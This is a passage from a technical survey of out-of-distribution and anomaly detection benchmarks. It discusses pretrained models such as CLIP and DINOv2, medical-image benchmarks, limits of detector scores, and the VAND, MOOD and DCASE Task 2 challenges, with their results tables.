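Large pretrained models learn from far more varied images than those in ImageNet, so their features might also describe objects outside its 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues tested two such models, CLIP and DINOv2. CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing each image with the class names. DINOv2 cannot, so they added a linear classifier trained on ImageNet. They compared both models with an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same size and architecture, using softmax and the maximum logit as detectors.

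CLIP did substantially better than the ordinary classifier on far-OOD images in both the standard and full-spectrum tests, but its near-OOD results were mixed. DINOv2 did better on every OOD detection test and also classified ID images more accurately. Zhang and colleagues were cautious about CLIP because most existing detectors don't work with it, and the one designed for it in 2022 was equivalent to softmax.

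Larger models don't solve the problem. Li and colleagues tested twelve models of various sizes on ImageNet-OOD. On the largest version of DINOv2, even a linear classifier trained on labelled OOD examples fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC. The best of six ordinary detectors always did worse than this classifier, by a margin that stayed large as the models grew. An additional comparison covered 54 models.

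These scores are also harder to interpret than those of networks trained only on ImageNet. CLIP was probably trained on many captioned pictures of elephant seals, a class that the OOD test set NINCO treats as unknown. Flagging an elephant seal therefore shows that CLIP can detect when a familiar animal is missing from the list of class names, but not that it can detect something new. DINOv2's pretraining data included ImageNet-21K, the source of SSB-hard's images. Krumpl and colleagues used only networks trained on ImageNet to avoid such contamination.

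Recognising that an object is outside a classifier's classes can be valuable even if the pretrained model has seen such objects before. If a company deploys DINOv2 with a classifier for 1,000 products, most unexpected images will probably show things DINOv2 has seen. The benchmark result is less informative about detecting a newly invented product or a rare disease. A benchmark for such cases would need to use images of things that did not exist or were not public when the model was trained, as Fishyscapes did with new objects from the web.

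### Medical images

OpenMIBOOD applies OpenOOD's approach to medicine. Gutbrod and colleagues built three benchmarks from 14 datasets and evaluated 24 post-hoc detectors, using separate OOD images to choose settings.

| Benchmark | Known classes | Altered images of known classes | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG, tissue slides | Dividing cells, lookalikes, other tissue | Slides from other scanners | Other cancers, some from dogs | Cervical and breast cell samples |
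| PhaKIR, gallbladder surgery | Surgical instruments, or none | Frames with smoke | Instruments from other surgical videos | Bowel polyps, cataract surgery |
| OASIS-3, brain scans | Healthy, Alzheimer's disease | Another type of MRI, another scanner | Strokes, tumours, CT scans | Heart and abdomen scans |

The CT scans show why OpenOOD's label rule doesn't transfer easily. They come from the same group of people as the MRI scans and have the same diagnoses, so the rule would count them as ID. But CT shows brain shrinkage less clearly than MRI, and a classifier trained on MRI shouldn't be expected to read it reliably. Gutbrod and colleagues therefore count a dataset as near-OOD if its context differs enough to make the classifier unreliable.

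Detector rankings from benchmarks of everyday photographs did not hold on medical images. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that a developer who used those benchmarks to pick the best detectors would probably get poor results on medical images. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, feature-based detectors do best on OpenMIBOOD, whereas ASH, an activation-shaping method, leads on ImageNet with ResNet-50.

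The small number of classes may be one reason. With two classes, as in OASIS-3, the softmax probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits, while the feature vector has many more dimensions in which a tumour could look unusual. On ImageNet, the 1,000 logits give logit-based detectors far more information.

Gutbrod and colleagues count OOD images as positive but describe FPR95 as the false positive rate when the detector classifies 95% of the *ID* data correctly, so their FPR95 values may not be comparable with those of OpenOOD v1.5.

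### Whether detectors measure novelty at all

Li and colleagues argue that these inconsistencies come from a more basic problem. The goal of OOD detection is to determine whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Feature-based detectors instead measure whether the network's features for the input are far from those of the training data, and logit-based detectors measure whether the network is uncertain which known class to choose. Either measurement often gives the right answer, but when it doesn't, the detector makes an error that a better formula cannot remove.

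Feature-based detectors fail when the network gives known and unknown objects the same features. For example, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs features similar to those of cats. These detectors also fail when the network has useful features but the detector cannot identify them. Li and colleagues used the OOD data to choose the best number of feature directions for the Mahalanobis distance, an unfair advantage that raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average across four ImageNet networks. For the two transformers, this gain closed nearly all of the gap between the detector and a linear classifier trained on labelled OOD images.

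Detectors based on logits reject some ID images and accept many OOD ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, and a good classifier should be unsure which label to choose. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these images and tested how well detectors separated them from ImageNet-OOD. The AUROC was only about 60%, because the detectors treated ordinary but ambiguous pictures as unknown. Networks were also often confident about OOD images. Across 14 models, logit-based detectors missed over 60% of OOD images on average at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

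Li and colleagues then tested several proposed remedies:

- *Combining features and logits.* A sum of the Mahalanobis and softmax scores helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.
- *An extra class for unknown objects.* They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It then recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.
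- *Uncertainty about the network's weights.* The disagreement that Bayesian methods and ensembles measure shrinks with more training data, although unknown objects are as common as before. In an experiment with three known classes, detection got worse as the amount of training data grew.

Generative models, which estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution, seem to avoid the problem because they don't depend on classes. But Li and colleagues showed that a better generative model can be a worse detector. In their example, ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD values one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ID data treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although only 2 is likely to be OOD. Its AUROC is

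$$\Phi(\sqrt{2})^2 + \left(1 - \Phi(\sqrt{2})\right)^2 \approx 85.5\%.$$

A model that wrongly places the ID mean far below zero gives higher anomaly scores to larger values. Its AUROC is $\Phi(\sqrt{2})$, or 92.1%, which is the best possible here. The ideal score is the ratio of the OOD probability to the ID probability, and nobody can compute this ratio without assumptions about the OOD data.

### How far the argument reaches

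Some of the evidence is weaker than the general argument. Li and colleagues found that logit-based detectors did no better than chance on the "striped" pictures in Textures, but Bitterwolf and colleagues had found that some of those pictures show zebras, which are an ImageNet class.

A language test by Li and colleagues has a similar problem. They trained a model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, then tested it on SNLI, another dataset for the same task. The detectors failed to flag more than 95% of the SNLI examples as OOD. But SNLI has the same three labels as the training data, so under the label rule of most image benchmarks these examples are ID and the detectors were right to accept them.

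The claim that some errors are irreducible also depends on which features are used. Li and colleagues estimate the best possible result with a linear classifier that uses only the network's final features. A nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, and GRAM also uses earlier layers, which may still contain information about an unknown object.

The amount of irreducible error also varies between test sets. Little of the error seems irreducible on OpenOOD's ImageNet test sets, where Lee and Kang's linear fit on all features was almost perfect when trained on other images from the same OOD dataset. The fit did much worse on datasets left out of training, which supports the other half of Li and colleagues' argument, that useful features often exist but a detector cannot identify them in advance.

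Krumpl and colleagues partly defend current detectors. If detectors measured only a classifier's uncertainty, they could not distinguish unknown objects from known ones that the classifier gets wrong. On the original ResNet-50, all 21 detectors distinguished the two significantly better than chance. Some combinations of other networks and detectors came close to chance, so the defence applies only when the detector suits the network.

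Li and colleagues acknowledge that extensive pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. They recommend that developers first decide whether a system should handle altered inputs or flag them, and that researchers look for ways to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Their own example of the extra class shows that such estimates need OOD examples similar to what the system will meet, but in settings such as autonomous driving, the unknown objects differ each time.

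## Challenges with private test data in factories, medicine and machine sound

Engineers who look for faults often have many normal examples and very few faulty ones. A factory can photograph thousands of good parts but cannot collect every possible defect in advance. Three recurring challenges reproduce this situation: VAND for factory products, MOOD for medical scans, and Task 2 of DCASE for machine sounds. Participants train on normal data, and the organisers keep the answers to the final test private.

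| | VAND, industrial track | MOOD | DCASE Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Photographs of defect-free products | Normal brain MRI and abdominal CT scans | Recordings of machines running normally |
| Labelled faults for development | A public test set | A toy set of six scans | Recordings of other machine types |
| What participants submit | Anomaly maps, with and without a threshold | The detector in a software container | Anomaly scores and yes-or-no decisions |
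| What stays private | Labels of two test sets | Test scans and labels | Labels of the final recordings |
| Ranking | Average of two ranks by pixel F1 | One ranking for scans, one for pixels | Harmonic mean of AUC values |

MOOD's organisers run the detectors themselves, as in Fishyscapes. VAND and DCASE are closer to SegmentMeIfYouCan, since participants have the test images or recordings but not the labels.

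### MVTec AD reaches its ceiling

MVTec Software published MVTec AD in 2019 and describes it as a dataset of more than 5,000 images of fifteen objects and textures, with every defect outlined. *A Review of Benchmarks for Visual Defect Detection in the Manufacturing Industry* (2023) counts 3,629 training images, all defect-free, and 1,725 test images. Because the test labels are public, developers can check a detector against them as often as they like.

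The dataset's best-known metric for locating defects is AU-PRO, which gives small and large defects equal weight. If a test set has K defect regions $C_1, \dots, C_K$ and a detector flags the pixels $P_t$ at threshold t, the per-region overlap is

$$\text{PRO}(t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|C_k \cap P_t|}{|C_k|}.$$

AU-PRO averages PRO over false positive rates from 0 to a limit L:

$$\text{AU-PRO}_L = \frac{1}{L}\int_0^L \text{PRO}\; d(\text{FPR}).$$

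AU-PRO depends heavily on L, the upper limit on the false positive rate. If PRO rises linearly from 0 to 90% as the false positive rate goes from 0 to 5%, and then stays at 90%, AU-PRO is 82.5% with a limit of 30% but only 45% with a limit of 5%. Papers on MVTec AD usually use 30%, whereas papers on its successor often use 5%.

By 2025 the leading methods on MVTec AD were often less than one percentage point apart in AU-PRO, according to *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025). Gaps that small can come from randomness in training. On the new dataset introduced in the paper, state-of-the-art methods averaged below 60%. Part of this drop may come from a stricter limit on the false-positive rate, so it doesn't measure exactly how much harder the new images are.

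### New products and changed lighting

MVTec AD 2 contains more than 8,000 images of eight products. Some are transparent (vials and fruit jelly) or reflective (cans and sheet metal), and others overlap in loose piles (rice, walnuts and wall plugs). The eighth, fabric, varies a lot even without defects.

All the training images show the products under regular lighting. MVTec publishes labels for one part of the test data, and developers can get scores on the rest only through its evaluation server. This private part has two sets, one with the same lighting as the training images and one that shows the same scenes under lighting drawn at random from four to six conditions for each product. The difference between a detector's scores on the two sets therefore comes mainly from the lighting.

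### VAND from 2023 to 2025

The Visual Anomaly and Novelty Detection (VAND) workshop at CVPR, a large computer vision conference, held its first challenge in 2023. The challenge tested detectors on products for which they had either no training images or at most ten. *APRIL-GAN* (2023) took first place in the track without training images. It located defects on simple products well but also flagged some normal components on circuit boards. *2nd Place Winning Solution for the CVPR2023 Visual Anomaly and Novelty Detection* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) combined large pretrained models such as Segment Anything and guided them with prompts based on expert knowledge.

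In 2024 the organisers added a robustness track, for which they artificially altered the test images of MVTec AD. In 2025 they replaced these images with MVTec AD 2, which includes real lighting changes. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules and results of the 2025 edition.

Participants uploaded two maps for each private image, one with continuous anomaly scores and one marking each pixel as normal or anomalous. The server computed F1 from the second map, so each team had to choose its thresholds without the private labels, unlike in SegmentMeIfYouCan's default procedure. The organisers averaged F1 over the eight products, ranked the entries on each private set, and averaged each entry's two ranks.

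Each account could submit twice a week, or about 14 times before the deadline. A team could exceed this limit by opening several accounts. Entrants also had to publish their code and a report, which the organisers reviewed. Ten teams published both, and five entries passed.

The table gives pixel F1 as a percentage. The last column shows the share of the first score that each method lost when the lighting varied.

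| Method | Regular lighting | Mixed lighting | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISVL (winner) | 53.8 | 51.4 | 4.4 |
| RoBiS | 51.0 | 46.5 | 8.8 |
| ASEG | 50.4 | 44.5 | 11.8 |
| SuperAD | 47.8 | 43.2 | 9.6 |
| Filter-Former | 44.4 | 39.7 | 10.7 |
| MSFlow (baseline) | 21.8 | 9.0 | 58.7 |
| RD++ (baseline) | 19.2 | 16.7 | 13.0 |
| RD (baseline) | 18.1 | 16.7 | 7.7 |
| SimpleNet (baseline) | 17.7 | 8.7 | 50.9 |
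| EfficientAD (baseline) | 15.4 | 8.0 | 48.1 |
| DSR (baseline) | 10.9 | 9.5 | 12.8 |
| PatchCore (baseline) | 3.7 | 3.4 | 8.1 |

MSFlow led the baselines under regular lighting but came fourth under mixed lighting, behind RD, RD++ and DSR. *SuperAD* (2025) reports a similar drop for MSFlow in AU-PRO with a 5% limit (51.1%), so a badly placed threshold is not the only cause.

In the organisers' table, the five valid entries rank in the same order on both sets. A later paper by an entrant in the 2026 challenge lists ASEG's F1 for each product, and these values average 47.5% under regular lighting rather than the organisers' 50.4%. With that score, ASEG would fall just behind SuperAD on that set but stay ahead under mixed lighting. It would still finish third overall, because the two methods would tie on average rank and ties go to the method with the smaller gap between its two scores.

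Four of the five entries built on INP-Former, a network that extracts normal patterns from an image and tries to rebuild the image from them. A scratch is hard to rebuild from normal patterns, so the reconstruction differs from the original there. The entrants also used larger images, stronger augmentation and better processing of the anomaly maps.

*Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) reports the effect of lighting by condition for two versions of the model on the public test images. Overexposure had little effect, raising the image-level AUROC by about one point. Underexposure lowered it by 2.6 points in one version and 4.0 in the other. One of the additional lighting changes lowered it by 5.1 points in one version but only 1.7 in the other. The latter version lost more in AU-PRO, 9.3 points against 4.3. Each product has only 4 to 12 normal images per condition, so these differences are uncertain.

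A second track in 2025 covered logical defects, such as a bottle of orange juice with a cherry label. Participants had at most eight normal images per product, and the test labels were public. The winner, FastLogSAD, reached an F1 of 93.6%, against 78.0% for the baseline WinCLIP and 77.3% for a random model. The random score is high because the metric uses the best possible threshold and about 63% of the images are defective, so flagging every image gives a good F1. Heckler-Kram and colleagues caution that the large pretrained models behind these entries may have been trained on the test images, which nobody can check.

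### One configuration for every product

In 2025 some teams used a different network for each product, and none reported running time or memory use. The organisers addressed both points in VAND's *Visual Anomaly and Novelty Detection 2026 Challenge* (2026). The industrial track required one architecture and one set of settings for all eight products, and the challenge offered a prize for the best trade-off between efficiency and performance. It also added a retail track on damaged goods in logistics.

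Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026), in *SuperADD*, entered a detector that trains no network. It works in five steps:

1. It cuts each normal image into overlapping patches and varies their brightness by up to 20%, as a stand-in for changes in lighting.
2. It runs the patches through DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model, and takes features from four layers.
3. It stores a reduced set of these features, dropping near-duplicates first.
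4. For a new image, it measures the distance from each small area to the nearest stored feature and averages the four layers.
5. It flags areas above a threshold, then closes small gaps in the flagged regions.

Roming and colleagues set the threshold by holding back an eighth of the normal training images, taking the 95th percentile of those images' anomaly scores and multiplying it by a constant. The original SuperAD used labelled test images to pick a separate threshold for each product. The new rule needs no images of defects, although the constant comes from the range, 1.3 to 1.5, that "worked well" in the team's experiments.

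SuperADD reached an F1 of 57.4% under regular lighting and 54.4% under mixed lighting, about three to four points above ISVL. Its relative loss was 5.3%, so it was no less sensitive to lighting than the 2025 winner. Results varied widely between products. On rice, F1 was about the same under both conditions (73.8% and 74.3%), but on cans it fell from 11.6% to 0.4%. SuperADD also trails RoBiS by 15 points on sheet metal, possibly because entrants could tune for each product in 2025.

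PatchCore has the lowest F1 in the table, although it was the best method on the original MVTec AD in OpenOOD's first version. Like SuperAD and SuperADD, it compares images with a store of normal features. This approach still works on the new dataset, where those two methods raised the F1 more than tenfold with stronger features, larger images and better thresholds.

### MOOD: hidden anomalies in medical scans

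The Medical Out-of-Distribution challenge (MOOD) has run at MICCAI, a medical image computing conference, since 2020. Its hidden test data mixes real diseases, image faults and artificial anomalies in brain MRI and abdominal CT scans. The challenge ranks detectors separately on recognising abnormal scans and on finding the abnormal pixels.

The 2020 and 2021 winners of the MOOD challenge created artificial anomalies by altering a small block inside each normal scan, then trained a segmentation network to outline the altered block. The 2022 winner did the same with random shapes instead of boxes, so that the network would not learn to look for boxes. *Achieving state-of-the-art performance in the Medical Out-of-Distribution (MOOD) challenge* (2023) reports that this entry came first in both rankings.

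The method suits a test that contains similar artificial anomalies. *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2022), by the runner-up in the 2022 ranking of whole scans, argues that MOOD consists mainly of synthetic anomalies made with known types of transformation. Hiding the scans does not help much if participants can guess how the organisers altered them. Fishyscapes had a related problem with the traces left by pasting objects into images.

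The runner-up reproduced the winning method and tested it on a separate benchmark, which included scans that differed in appearance as well as content. On CT scans, the winning method had an AUROC of 56%, barely better than guessing. The runner-up's own method, IHF, trains no model, and its developers say it did well on both tests.

This comparison has two weaknesses. IHF won on a benchmark built by its own developers. The MOOD winner also learns to find local changes inside a scan, so it may still be useful for finding a tumour even if it can't recognise that a whole scan came from an unfamiliar source. Still, the result shows that first place in MOOD is a poor guide to performance on other kinds of unfamiliar scan.

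Both methods could look perfect on easy data. Every version of IHF had an AUROC of 100% on MOOD's toy set, but that set has only three abnormal MRI scans and three abnormal CT scans.

### DCASE Task 2: machines that change how they run

DCASE, a yearly challenge on detecting and classifying sounds, added a task on faulty machines in 2020. Its organisers have since changed the task several times, usually to add a requirement of real factories that it had lacked.

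| Year | Main change |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Detect unknown faults after training on normal sounds only |
| 2021 | Training and test recordings differ in their conditions, and detectors may adapt |
| 2022 | Detectors must handle both sets of conditions without adapting |
| 2023 | Detectors must work on new machine types |
| 2025 | New machine types again, with no tuning for individual machines |
| 2026 | Microphones at several distances from the machine record at the same time |

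DCASE calls the conditions that dominate the training recordings the source domain and the changed conditions the target domain. For example, a fan might run at a different speed or stand in a noisier hall. According to *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2023 Challenge Task 2* (2023), methods from the 2020 task could not distinguish a normal sound under new conditions from a fault, so their performance could drop.

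The 2021 task let participants adapt a detector to the new conditions. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2021 Challenge Task 2* (2021) reports 75 submissions from 26 teams and two successful approaches among the top five. Some teams combined a model of the normal sounds with outlier exposure, using sounds from other machines as the outliers. Others trained a network to identify machines and then modelled the normal sounds in its features.

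Adapting a detector requires someone to notice that conditions have changed. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2022 Challenge Task 2* (2022) points out that background noise can come from many sources around a machine, which makes the cause of a change hard to find. From 2022 the organisers therefore asked for detectors that work under both sets of conditions without knowing which set applies.

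A company that installs a detector on a new type of machine may not have time to tune it, so the 2023 organisers introduced the "first-shot problem". *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2* (2025) keeps this problem and supplies sounds from machine types new to participants.

The 2026 edition, DCASE's *Noise-aware Unsupervised Anomalous Sound Detection for Machine Condition Monitoring* (2026), used five machines in its final test: a toy drone, a toothbrush, a sewing machine, a sander and a dust collector. A team from MERL, a Mitsubishi Electric research laboratory, won with an official score of 70.2 (DCASE, 2026). The next team scored 65.5 and the organisers' baseline 59.8. Of the 52 teams in the results table, 24 scored below the baseline.

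The team table does not separate source (familiar) and target (new) conditions. Its values reproduce the official scores only if each AUC is counted twice and each partial AUC once, which suggests that the listed AUC is the harmonic mean of the AUCs under the two conditions. The baseline's AUC of 56.5% on the toy drone could therefore mean 56.5% under both conditions, or about 75% under source conditions and 45% under target conditions. The difference would matter to a factory that often changes its machines' speed.

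The official score also doesn't depend on thresholds, and many teams chose theirs badly. Three teams flagged every recording in the final test as faulty. Since half the recordings were faulty, this gave them an F1 of 66.7%, better than the winner's on four of the five machines.

### Whether private data or a shift changed the leaders

In machine sound, the systems that led on the development data did not lead on the hidden test. The table shows scores calculated with the official formula from the development results that DCASE lists for seven other machine types.

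| 2026 entry | Development score | Hidden test score |
|---|---|---|
| AAU | 70.7 | 62.6 |
| KIST | 69.4 | 57.3 |
| MERL | 67.0 | 70.2 |
| CUMT | 66.8 | 65.5 |
| Baseline | 57.8 | 59.8 |

AAU and KIST had the two highest development scores. On the hidden test, KIST fell below the baseline, while MERL rose from seventh place to first. The teams seem to have computed their own development scores, since one team reported values between 0 and 1 instead of percentages. Small differences between those scores may therefore be unreliable. The test used new machines as well as hidden labels, so a detector that did worse on it may have been tuned too closely to the development machines, or it may suit the new ones less well.

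For factory parts, public test results were poor predictors of private results on individual products. SuperADD's F1 on wall plugs was 79.2% on the public test images but 26.4% on the private ones under regular lighting, a difference Roming and colleagues attribute to subtler defects in the private set. On cans, F1 rose from 0% to 11.6%. Averaged over the eight products, the public and private scores were much closer (62.6% and 57.4%). The lighting shift changed the ranking of the older baselines more than that of the leading entries.

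In medicine, methods trained on artificial anomalies did best on hidden tests three years in a row. The 2022 runner-up outperformed the winner only when its own team tested both methods on different kinds of unfamiliar scans.
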